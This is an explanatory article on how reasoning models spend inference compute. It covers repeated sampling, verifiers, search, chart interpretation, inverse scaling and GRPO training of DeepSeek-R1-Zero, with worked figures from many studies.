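# Test-time compute and the speed of AI progress in particular domains

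## What reasoning models are and what is in dispute

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and other laboratories had their own within a few months. Scores in mathematics, science and programming rose sharply over the same period. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise the new training explains, and about whether there have been similar gains in fields where computers cannot check the answer.

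### Two places to spend compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, then selects one, appends it and repeats. Each new token requires another round of computation, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 100 times as much computation to produce as an answer of 100.

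A model learns to predict the next token in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. It processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This stage takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Developers call all later training post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. This requires a way to score attempts but no written example solutions.

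Developers therefore need compute, the amount of calculation a job takes, at two stages. A developer pays for training once. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is what the trained model uses to produce an answer, and it must be paid for with every question. If training costs T and an average answer costs I, then N answers cost T + N × I. The cost per answer was tiny for ordinary chatbots. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Noam Brown (2026) put a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under one cent. Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, presents them as a way of scaling up I after years in which developers had mostly scaled up T.

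The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces while working towards the answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so the model can write down a partial result and build on it, or return to an earlier step and correct it.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to test whether any of this helps. A common one in this literature is the AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American high-school students. Every answer is a number, so a short program can mark it.

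### From game search to DeepSeek-R1

Game-playing programs used compute at the moment of decision long before chatbots did. In 2015, Claudico, a poker program from Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost. Until then, research groups had competed largely by building bigger models of the game. Brown's later programs planned during play, and he cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which searched through possible continuations before each move, as another example of this approach.

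*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training compute can substitute for test-time compute. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. He then varied how many positions the networks trained for the 9 × 9 board searched before each move, from 1 to 512. At equal playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced roughly a fifteenfold increase in search. Jones had expected search to require much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he attributed this to search having to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

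At his exchange rate, whether more training reduces total compute depends on the volume of use. Ten times the training adds 9T and cuts N × I by fourteen-fifteenths, so total compute falls only if N × I was already more than about 9.6 times T. Below that point, a developer uses less compute by leaving the network alone and searching longer. Hex has exact rules and a definite winner, and the same rate may not hold for language.

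Language models had no obvious counterpart to search until researchers at Google found a crude one. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before each question. One question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but it worked through the subtraction and addition to reach 9 when the examples included steps. Including the steps more than doubled the share of problems that the largest models solved on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and performance on single-step problems barely improved or got worse.

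Wei and colleagues also tested whether extra computation would improve scores without any reasoning in words. They had the model write a row of dots before answering, about as long as the equation the problem called for, and scores stayed about the same. Putting the explanation after the answer did not help either. In those models, at least, extra tokens helped only if they spelled out the reasoning before the answer.

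According to an early-2025 article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, models such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less from being prompted to reason for longer. Reinforcement learning let models gain more from longer reasoning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME (9.3% in the appendix), while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute. OpenAI disclosed little about its method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning models and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check was enough to produce long chains of thought.

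Reasoning training is now standard at the frontier. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its September 2026 table, every model that has set an overall record since o1's release is a reasoning model. Its separate list of record-setters without such training ends with GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Models also run for longer. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad took hours, and systems that add software around models now run for days or weeks.

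### Reading a logarithmic axis

OpenAI's evidence that o1 improved with compute was two charts of accuracy against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Many results in this field are presented in such charts, which are easy to misread.

Suppose a model scores 20% with one unit of compute per question, and each tenfold rise in compute adds 20 points. Its score is then 20 + 20 × log₁₀(C), where C is the number of units, and a chart with compute on a logarithmic axis shows a straight line.

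| Compute per question | Score | Extra compute for the last 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – |
| 10 | 40% | 9 |
| 100 | 60% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 900 |

The third rise takes 100 times as much compute as the first for the same 20 points. Each additional point takes about 12% more compute, which is very little at the left of the chart but over 100 units at the right. By the same formula, a method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result moves the whole line one step to the left, adding 20 points at every compute budget. No such line can stay straight forever, because benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%.

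In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a straight line on this kind of chart looks like healthy progress but means that costs must grow exponentially to keep progress constant. OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axis, so outsiders could not work out the price of any point. Ord's main example was o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. o3 scored far above o1, but the cheaper version of o3 used more than 10 times the inference compute of the cheaper o1, and the more expensive version used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark. Ord thought o3 was probably more efficient, but the chart had no two points that could be compared at equal cost. The prices are from early 2025, but the same difficulty arises whenever a new model comes with a larger budget.

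### Three claims in one

People who say that reasoning models sped up AI progress usually make three claims: that recent gains have been fast, that these gains are concentrated in certain domains, and that reasoning training and inference compute caused them. Each claim could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Speed is the most straightforward to test, because it requires only a long series of comparable scores and a fair test of whether the slope changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later, held-back results. On three of the four measures, it found strong evidence for a speed-up over a single straight line. Those three included the ECI and the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation, which is the length of task, in skilled-human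 time, that a model completes half the time. However, the spacing of an index depends on the statistical model behind it, so a point gained in 2026 may not represent as much ability as a point gained in 2023. A record score also shows little about efficiency unless the cost per answer is reported with it, which was Ord's complaint about o3.

Showing that gains are concentrated requires comparing the same models over the same period on different kinds of tasks. Early evidence suggested that they were concentrated. OpenAI's evaluators preferred o1-preview, the early version of o1, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some writing and language tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored about 60% in both physics and biology, while o1 scored 33 points higher in physics and fewer than 8 points higher in biology.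 These are small subsets of a small benchmark, so the contrast is suggestive at best. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, also found only modest gains for o1 on its puzzles, though o3 closed much of that gap within months.

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI notes that the three measures with a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where correctness is easy to verify and laboratories have deliberately sought improvement. But the measure without a speed-up is based on WeirdML, which is also an automatically scored programming test. WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. If so, the gains depend on what laboratories train for, and easy checking only makes that training possible. There are also only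 about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too few to show a speed-up. Benchmark designers like automatic marking for the same reason that trainers do, so the fields where gains might be smallest also have the fewest good long-running tests, which makes differences between fields hard to measure.

The causal claim is the hardest of the three to establish, although it is often treated as settled. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research by an international panel of experts, attributed advances in science and programming to techniques such as long chains of thought. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to greater inference compute, but adds that more compute in initial training also continues to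 improve models.

The timing only loosely supports the claim. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1, and the break in METR's time horizons to October 2024. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates the METR break to February or March 2024 instead, and places several models without built-in chain of thought on the faster trend already. If the earlier date is right, something other than o1's method began the acceleration. But a break estimated from a few dozen models can easily be off by months, and laboratories were presumably using more reinforcement learning before any of them had a reasoning model to announce.

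Even exact dates would not separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, longer outputs, wider use of tools and better training data, because all four arrived within months of one another. The first two are hard to separate even in principle, because DeepSeek's model wrote longer and longer answers as its reinforcement learning went on, without being told to. Training data also complicates comparisons between models with and without reasoning training. When a reasoning model reaches a correct answer, its chain of thought is good training text for any other model. Epoch AI's 2025 article cites the strong AIME results of xAI's Grok 3 with reasoning switched off as a sign that models were already learning from such text. If models without reasoning training have been learning from it, comparing them with reasoning models understates the effect of reasoning training.

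Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful here than trend lines. Running one model at several token budgets isolates the effect of inference compute. Comparing a pre-trained model with and without reinforcement learning isolates the effect of that training, provided that both versions write answers of similar length. A third design removes the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. Longer reasoning cannot explain improvement under those conditions, but reinforcement learning, better data and larger pre-training runs still could.

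## Ways of spending more compute on one answer

The three main ways to spend more inference compute on a question are to let the model reason for longer, to run it many times and choose among the answers, and to search through partial solutions. Researchers often call all three test-time scaling and compare them by total compute, although they fail for different reasons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines them by treating everything a model could write as a tree. The question is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and each finished answer is a leaf. The methods spend compute on different parts of this tree.

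### One path, many leaves, or a search

A model can spend all its extra compute extending or correcting a single chain of thought. Reasoning models do this unaided. Outside software can also make a model continue by blocking the token that would end its answer, or by adding a phrase or a criticism for it to respond to. This method is easy to run, but a model that misreads the question at the start has to notice the mistake itself, because it has no other attempt to fall back on.

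A related method has the model revise a finished answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had to train Google's PaLM 2 to do this, because prompting alone was largely ineffective. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. The researchers favoured wrong answers that resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to fix mistakes instead of starting again. Accuracy kept rising with further revisions, even past the four in training. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers selected an answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last.

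The model can attempt the same question many times, and a selection rule then picks one answer. A majority vote picks the most common final answer, even if fewer than half of the attempts gave it. A verifier, such as a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves as it should), rules out the attempts that fail. Where there is no such check, best-of-N sampling can use a reward model (a second model that estimates the quality of an answer) to score the attempts and pick the one with the highest score. The attempts are independent, so they can all run at the same time.

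Search methods score answers before they are complete. Snell and colleagues trained a process reward model, which estimates after each step how likely a solution is to end in a correct answer. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, their beam search starts by having the model write 16 first steps, which the reward model scores. The program keeps the best 4 and has the model write 4 next steps for each, which makes 16 again. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds, and then chooses an answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Lookahead search, a variant that uses more compute, writes a few steps ahead before scoring each candidate.

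Search saves compute by dropping bad partial answers early, but it may also drop good ones. If it discards every partial answer that leads to a correct one, searching further will not help. Repeated sampling avoids this risk by finishing every attempt, but it spends compute on the hopeless ones.

### Why repeated attempts need a verifier

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

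pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts, since the probability that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

A majority vote will usually miss the correct answer, because on average only 2 of the 100 attempts are correct. If the model makes one particular mistake 10% of the time, that wrong answer gets about 10 votes and easily beats the correct one. More attempts do not help, because they only make the vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often. Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one but single attempts are unreliable.

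A perfect verifier turns the whole 87% into solved problems, but a slightly imperfect one can lose many of them. Suppose about 2 in every 100 attempts at a problem are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones. It will accept about 2 correct answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so a random choice among them is right only about half the time. Running 10,000 attempts doesn't change that proportion. The rarer correct answers are, the lower the verifier's false positive rate must be to maintain the same accuracy.

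For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average of the formula's results over all problems. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that putting the average p into the formula gives too high a result. If half the problems have p = 0.04 and the model can never solve the other half, the average p is still 0.02, and the formula gives 87% for 100 attempts. The model would actually solve only about 49% of the benchmark, because repeated sampling doesn't help with the problems it can never solve.

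*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling by running models up to 10,000 times per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, rose smoothly in almost every case as the number of runs increased. Most later work starts from this paper and one by Snell and colleagues, published within weeks of each other in mid-2024, but the idea is older. The programming system AlphaCode had already kept improving with up to a million samples per problem.

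The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" is from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. However, an issue counted towards the 56% if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. To match that figure, a developer would need equally good tests before anyone had fixed the issue.

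Brown and colleagues also tested selection without an automatic check. On a sample of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then selected answers by majority vote, by reward model and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer to nearly every problem, but that method chose a wrong answer for more than half of them.

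Lucky guesses could explain part of that gap, since an attempt on MATH counts as correct if its final answer is right. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct attempts on the easier GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, so guessing explains little there. Guessing is a more likely explanation for Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose score on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 attempts.

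These results explain why repeated sampling suits formal proof and code. In formal proof, a mathematician or a model writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. One correct proof among 10,000 attempts is enough, because the checker will find it. Unit tests are weaker, since they check only the cases someone thought to include, and they can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 122 of the test problems came with Python solutions, and for 35 of those the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Even so, a programmer can easily run tests on thousands of candidates, whereas no comparable check exists for an essay or a business plan.

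Selection has improved since 2024, but the gap remains. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers from recent open models to each of 186 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics competitions. A separate copy of one of the models then scored each answer without seeing the solution or any other answer.

| Model and reasoning effort | At least one of 80 correct | Selected answer correct | Gap (points) |
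|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 |

The scoring rule greatly affects accuracy. In another part of the same study, on 120 slightly older competition problems, a Qwen3 model answered 75.6% correctly with one attempt. A majority vote over 80 attempts raised this to 78.3%, while at least one attempt was correct on 91.7% of the problems. Selecting the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability per token lowered accuracy to 65.8%, because more attempts made it more likely that at least one would be wrong but have a high average probability.

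### The best method depends on the problem and the model

Snell and colleagues tested which method makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. They ran PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems and sorted them into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Beam search clearly outperformed best-of-N sampling with small budgets. With large budgets it often did worse, because it favoured solutions that the reward model scored highly but that didn't solve the problem. Some of these ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others consisted of only one or two steps.

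Results varied widely with problem difficulty, which the averages did not show. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth levels, where the model rarely found a correct solution without guidance. None of the methods made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems. The best way to use revision also depended on difficulty. The model did best on easy problems when it spent the whole budget revising one answer, while harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. This makes sense if the model's first answer to an easy problem is usually nearly correct, whereas a hard problem may require a different approach.

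Snell and colleagues matched or nearly matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute by choosing the best method for each difficulty level. Search needed 16 attempts instead of 64, and revision needed 64 instead of 256. These figures exclude the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. That estimate took 2,048 attempts per problem, far more than the method saved, so a practical system would need to judge difficulty with much less compute. They also compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger at equal total compute. Extra inference was often the better use of compute on problems that the smaller model could sometimes solve, but more pre-training helped more on the hardest ones.

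Studies from 2025 confirmed that the choice of method matters but disagreed about how to choose. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tested several models and process reward models on MATH-500 and AIME problems. The best method depended heavily on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. With the right combination, a model with 1 billion parameters scored higher on MATH-500 than one with 405 billion. Such results apply more to mathematics benchmarks than to models in general, because a reward model trained on mathematical steps gives the small model help it would not have in other domains.

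*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models, from 7 to 235 billion parameters, on three sets of AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond. Beam search did badly. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-235B solved 33.3% of the problems with beam search and 83.3% by majority vote over eight attempts, using about the same number of tokens. This result is compatible with that of Snell and colleagues because their beam search relied on a trained reward model. Agarwal and colleagues instead ranked partial solutions by the probability the model itself assigned to them, which can be very high even for a bad partial solution.

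They concluded that no method is best everywhere, but with plenty of compute they recommend a majority vote over as many attempts as possible, for every type of model and for both easy and hard problems. With little compute, their advice depends on the type of model. For some models, they recommend starting several attempts and taking the first to finish; for others, they recommend a single ordinary attempt. Difficulty mattered so much to Snell and colleagues partly because they had a process reward model and a model trained to revise, and both helped more on some problems than on others. Without such tools, there are fewer methods to choose from. The AIME sets are also small enough that one or two problems can reverse a ranking. In September 2026, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, still described the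 choice between one long chain and many shorter ones as actively debated.

The gain from extra compute also depends on the benchmark. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) plots the accuracy of 19 open models against the number of arithmetic operations per question. Accuracy levelled off below 10^16 operations on GSM8K and MATH-500, but kept rising well beyond that point on the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond before levelling off there too. Most of the points are different models answering once, so the curves mix the effect of extra compute with differences between models. Still, extra inference can seem useless on an easy benchmark because few questions are left to solve.

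### From 20% to 80%

Ord noted in the Forethought article on logarithmic charts that the curves in *Large Language Monkeys* look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, much like OpenAI's chart for o1. As a rough rule of thumb, going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much compute. The pass@k formula could explain this factor.

Going from 20% to 80% would take only ln(0.2)/ln(0.8), or about 7 times as many attempts, if every problem in a benchmark were equally hard. Real benchmarks require more because they mix problems that the model solves half the time with others that it solves once in a thousand tries. If about as many problems have a success rate between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve a similar number of new problems, and the curve is straight when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis. A rise of 60 percentage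 points for a hundredfold increase means 30 points for each tenfold increase, so the success rates would have to spread over slightly more than three powers of ten.

This spread differs between benchmarks and models, so the factor of 100 is only a guide. On SWE-bench Lite, 250 times as many attempts added 40 points. On MATH, 100 times as many attempts added only 15 points to the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because it was already 83%. The coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 times as many attempts.

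The pattern also breaks down if the model never succeeds. None of the Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, probably because their training data contained little code. Hariri and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b answer 3,600 graduate-level questions 80 times each at high effort, and it got 650 of them wrong every time. Repeated attempts can also become impractical as problems get longer. Laber and colleagues gave models of different sizes lists of numbers to add and found that the chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. If the chance of success per attempt falls this way, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

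Ord concluded that the shape of o1's curve was not enough to distinguish it from brute-force sampling. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

The curves have similar shapes but measure different things. *Large Language Monkeys* plots coverage, which assumes that something will pick out the correct attempt. OpenAI's charts show the accuracy of the answers o1 submitted on a contest, where it had no answer key to consult. Without a verifier, the accuracy of repeated sampling would have levelled off early, as it did on MATH. If o1's accuracy kept rising along a similar line, the model must have been doing some of the selection itself.

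A direct test would run both methods on the same problems at the same cost. Ord suggested looking for a curve with a steeper slope or a higher plateau, not just one that has moved to the left. By that standard, larger models were a modest improvement in *Large Language Monkeys*, because within a family their curves had about the same slope as those of smaller models and only started further along. Ord's example of a better curve came from human experts, whose scores in METR's tests on machine-learning research tasks rose more steeply with extra time than those of any model compared, including o1-preview.

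Hariri and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b come closer to such a test. At least one of 80 attempts was correct for 72.6% of the competition problems at low reasoning effort and 93.5% at high effort. With longer reasoning, the model therefore solved problems that it had missed in all 80 short attempts, which even perfect selection among those attempts could not have solved. But the longer attempts also used more tokens, and the comparison does not show how many problems the model would have solved at low effort with the same total number of tokens.

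### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More compute can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer, so they designed five tasks to make accuracy fall. In some, the model has to count objects while ignoring irrelevant details, and in others it has to make numerical predictions from data that contain misleading correlations. On such tasks, longer reasoning can strengthen a mistaken approach instead of correcting it. They counted a result as inverse scaling only if accuracy fell by more than 2 points as reasoning grew longer and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

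These tasks were built to cause failure, so they cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use. But they show that good results on arithmetic don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Gema and colleagues also tried older tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and found little decline in performance with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning and larger model size therefore seem to cause failures for different reasons.

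Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is harder to interpret because models write more when a problem is difficult for them. According to Prucs and colleagues, 97% of the models they evaluated used more compute on wrong answers than on correct ones, but this doesn't mean the extra reasoning caused the errors. Agarwal and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing short and long attempts only on problems that had both. On easy problems, shorter attempts were more accurate for all eight models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was correct in 95% of its short attempts and 72% of its long ones. On hard problems, the results varied by model. R1 still did better with short attempts (61% against 48%), while Qwen3-32B did much better with long ones (45% against 22%).

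Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning algorithm behind each model, but their evidence is thin. One of the models they class as benefiting from long reasoning is a smaller copy of R1, and its accuracy on hard problems was 34% for long attempts and 33% for short ones. Even among attempts at the same problem, those that go wrong may run longer because the model generates more text to correct the mistake. Only an experiment that controls the length of reasoning can separate this effect from any effect of length on accuracy.

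Work on models that answer questions about audio suggests that training can remove inverse scaling. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model without reasoning training became much less accurate when it had to reason for longer. Standard reinforcement learning stopped the drop, but results were erratic and longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. When the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overlong reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens, which suggests that the best length for a chain of thought can be quite short. Reasoning models in mathematics use far longer chains, so the result may not carry over.

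### What a score measures

A benchmark score describes a whole system, because the same model can be used in many ways. Hariri and colleagues say a report should specify the prompt, the method for sampling tokens, the selection rule, any verifier, the compute budget and the rule for stopping. Even a token limit can affect one setting and not another. When gpt-oss-20b ran on the competition problems with a limit of 81,920 tokens, 16% of its answers reached the limit at high effort and none did at low effort. Methods that make the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of compute, because a reward model or a verifier uses some too.

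The harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts, is also part of the system. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet one attempt per issue with Moatless Tools, an open-source harness for finding and editing code. GPT-4o solved 24.0% of the issues and Claude solved 26.7%. CodeStory Aide, which held the record at the time with 43%, used the same two models, so its 16-point lead over Claude did not come from a newer model. But it used the two models together as well as different software, so the whole lead can't be credited to the harness.

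## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Repeated sampling with a verifier finds correct answers but leaves the model unchanged, so the next problem takes as many attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards begins the same way, with many attempts and an automatic check, but then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely. If the training works, the model needs fewer attempts, perhaps only one.

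### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an earlier mathematics model. For each problem, the model writes several answers. A program checks them and gives each a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average.

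Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here. The result is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. The training procedure changes the parameters to make the tokens of the correct answer slightly more probable and those of the wrong answers slightly less probable, then moves on to other problems.

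An unusual result has a larger effect than a common one. If three of the four answers are correct, each correct answer is 0.25 above the mean, while the wrong one is 0.75 below it. The algorithm also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, because the check covers only the final result. If a correct answer includes a false start that the model later fixed, training makes the false start more likely too. Training distinguishes the useful steps only over many answers, because they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

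If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every difference from it is 0. The model has then used compute to write four answers and learned nothing from their correctness. This happens often with very hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 answers per group, all 16 will be wrong in about 85% of groups (0.99^16). For a problem it solves half the time, all 16 answers get the same reward in only about 1 group in 33,000. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always, and harder ones as it improves.

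Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, deal with this by leaving out any problem whose answers all received the same reward, and by dropping a problem once the model has solved it in at least 90% of attempts. They also tried subtracting the mean, which is the essential step, without dividing by the standard deviation, and found that this made little difference.

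GRPO also limits how far the model can change. It divides the probability of an answer under the new parameters by its probability under the parameters that produced it, and removes the incentive for further change once this ratio passes a set limit. It also adds a small penalty for moving far from an earlier copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second model instead of using a group average. This model, usually about as large as the first, predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves memory because developers need only two copies of the model's parameters instead of three. Predicting the reward is also difficult for long chains of thought, because the model may later reject what it wrote at the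 beginning.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems using one of its smaller models. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default value, but came close to GRPO after the researchers tuned that setting. At least in that test, GRPO's main advantages were therefore that it needed fewer computing resources and less tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first open demonstration of reinforcement learning on checkable answers at a large scale. DeepSeek trained it before R1, without any worked solutions to imitate.

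Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. Such solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking behind them. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and told it only to reason first and then answer. A simple program compared its mathematical answers with the known results and ran its code against test cases. The program gave one reward for correctness and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

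Each training step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, so R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built from the same pre-trained model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero also wrote much longer answers than a chat model, so the gap between the two models does not isolate the effect of training.

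The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, breaks down the MATH results by difficulty. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and then changed little. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. One would expect this from how GRPO calculates updates, since problems that the model nearly always solves stop contributing to training.

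Some of the test questions may have been in the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2024 AIME also took place before the pre-training data's July 2024 cutoff. However, R1, trained from the same base model, scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

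GRPO can explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training even though DeepSeek didn't reward length. If longer attempts at a problem succeed more often than shorter ones, they have higher advantages, and the habits that made them long become more common. DeepSeek also suggests that PPO's usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model may discourage long answers, because it adds up over every token. GRPO applies its penalty differently.

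At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the length and accuracy of the model's answers both jumped. The old limit had presumably been cutting some answers off.

The content of the reasoning changed as well. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became common after step 8,000. These are total counts, so longer answers explain part of the increase. The sharp rise in "wait" also came at about the same time as the higher token limit. The counts still show that the model learned to check its own work without examples written to teach this.

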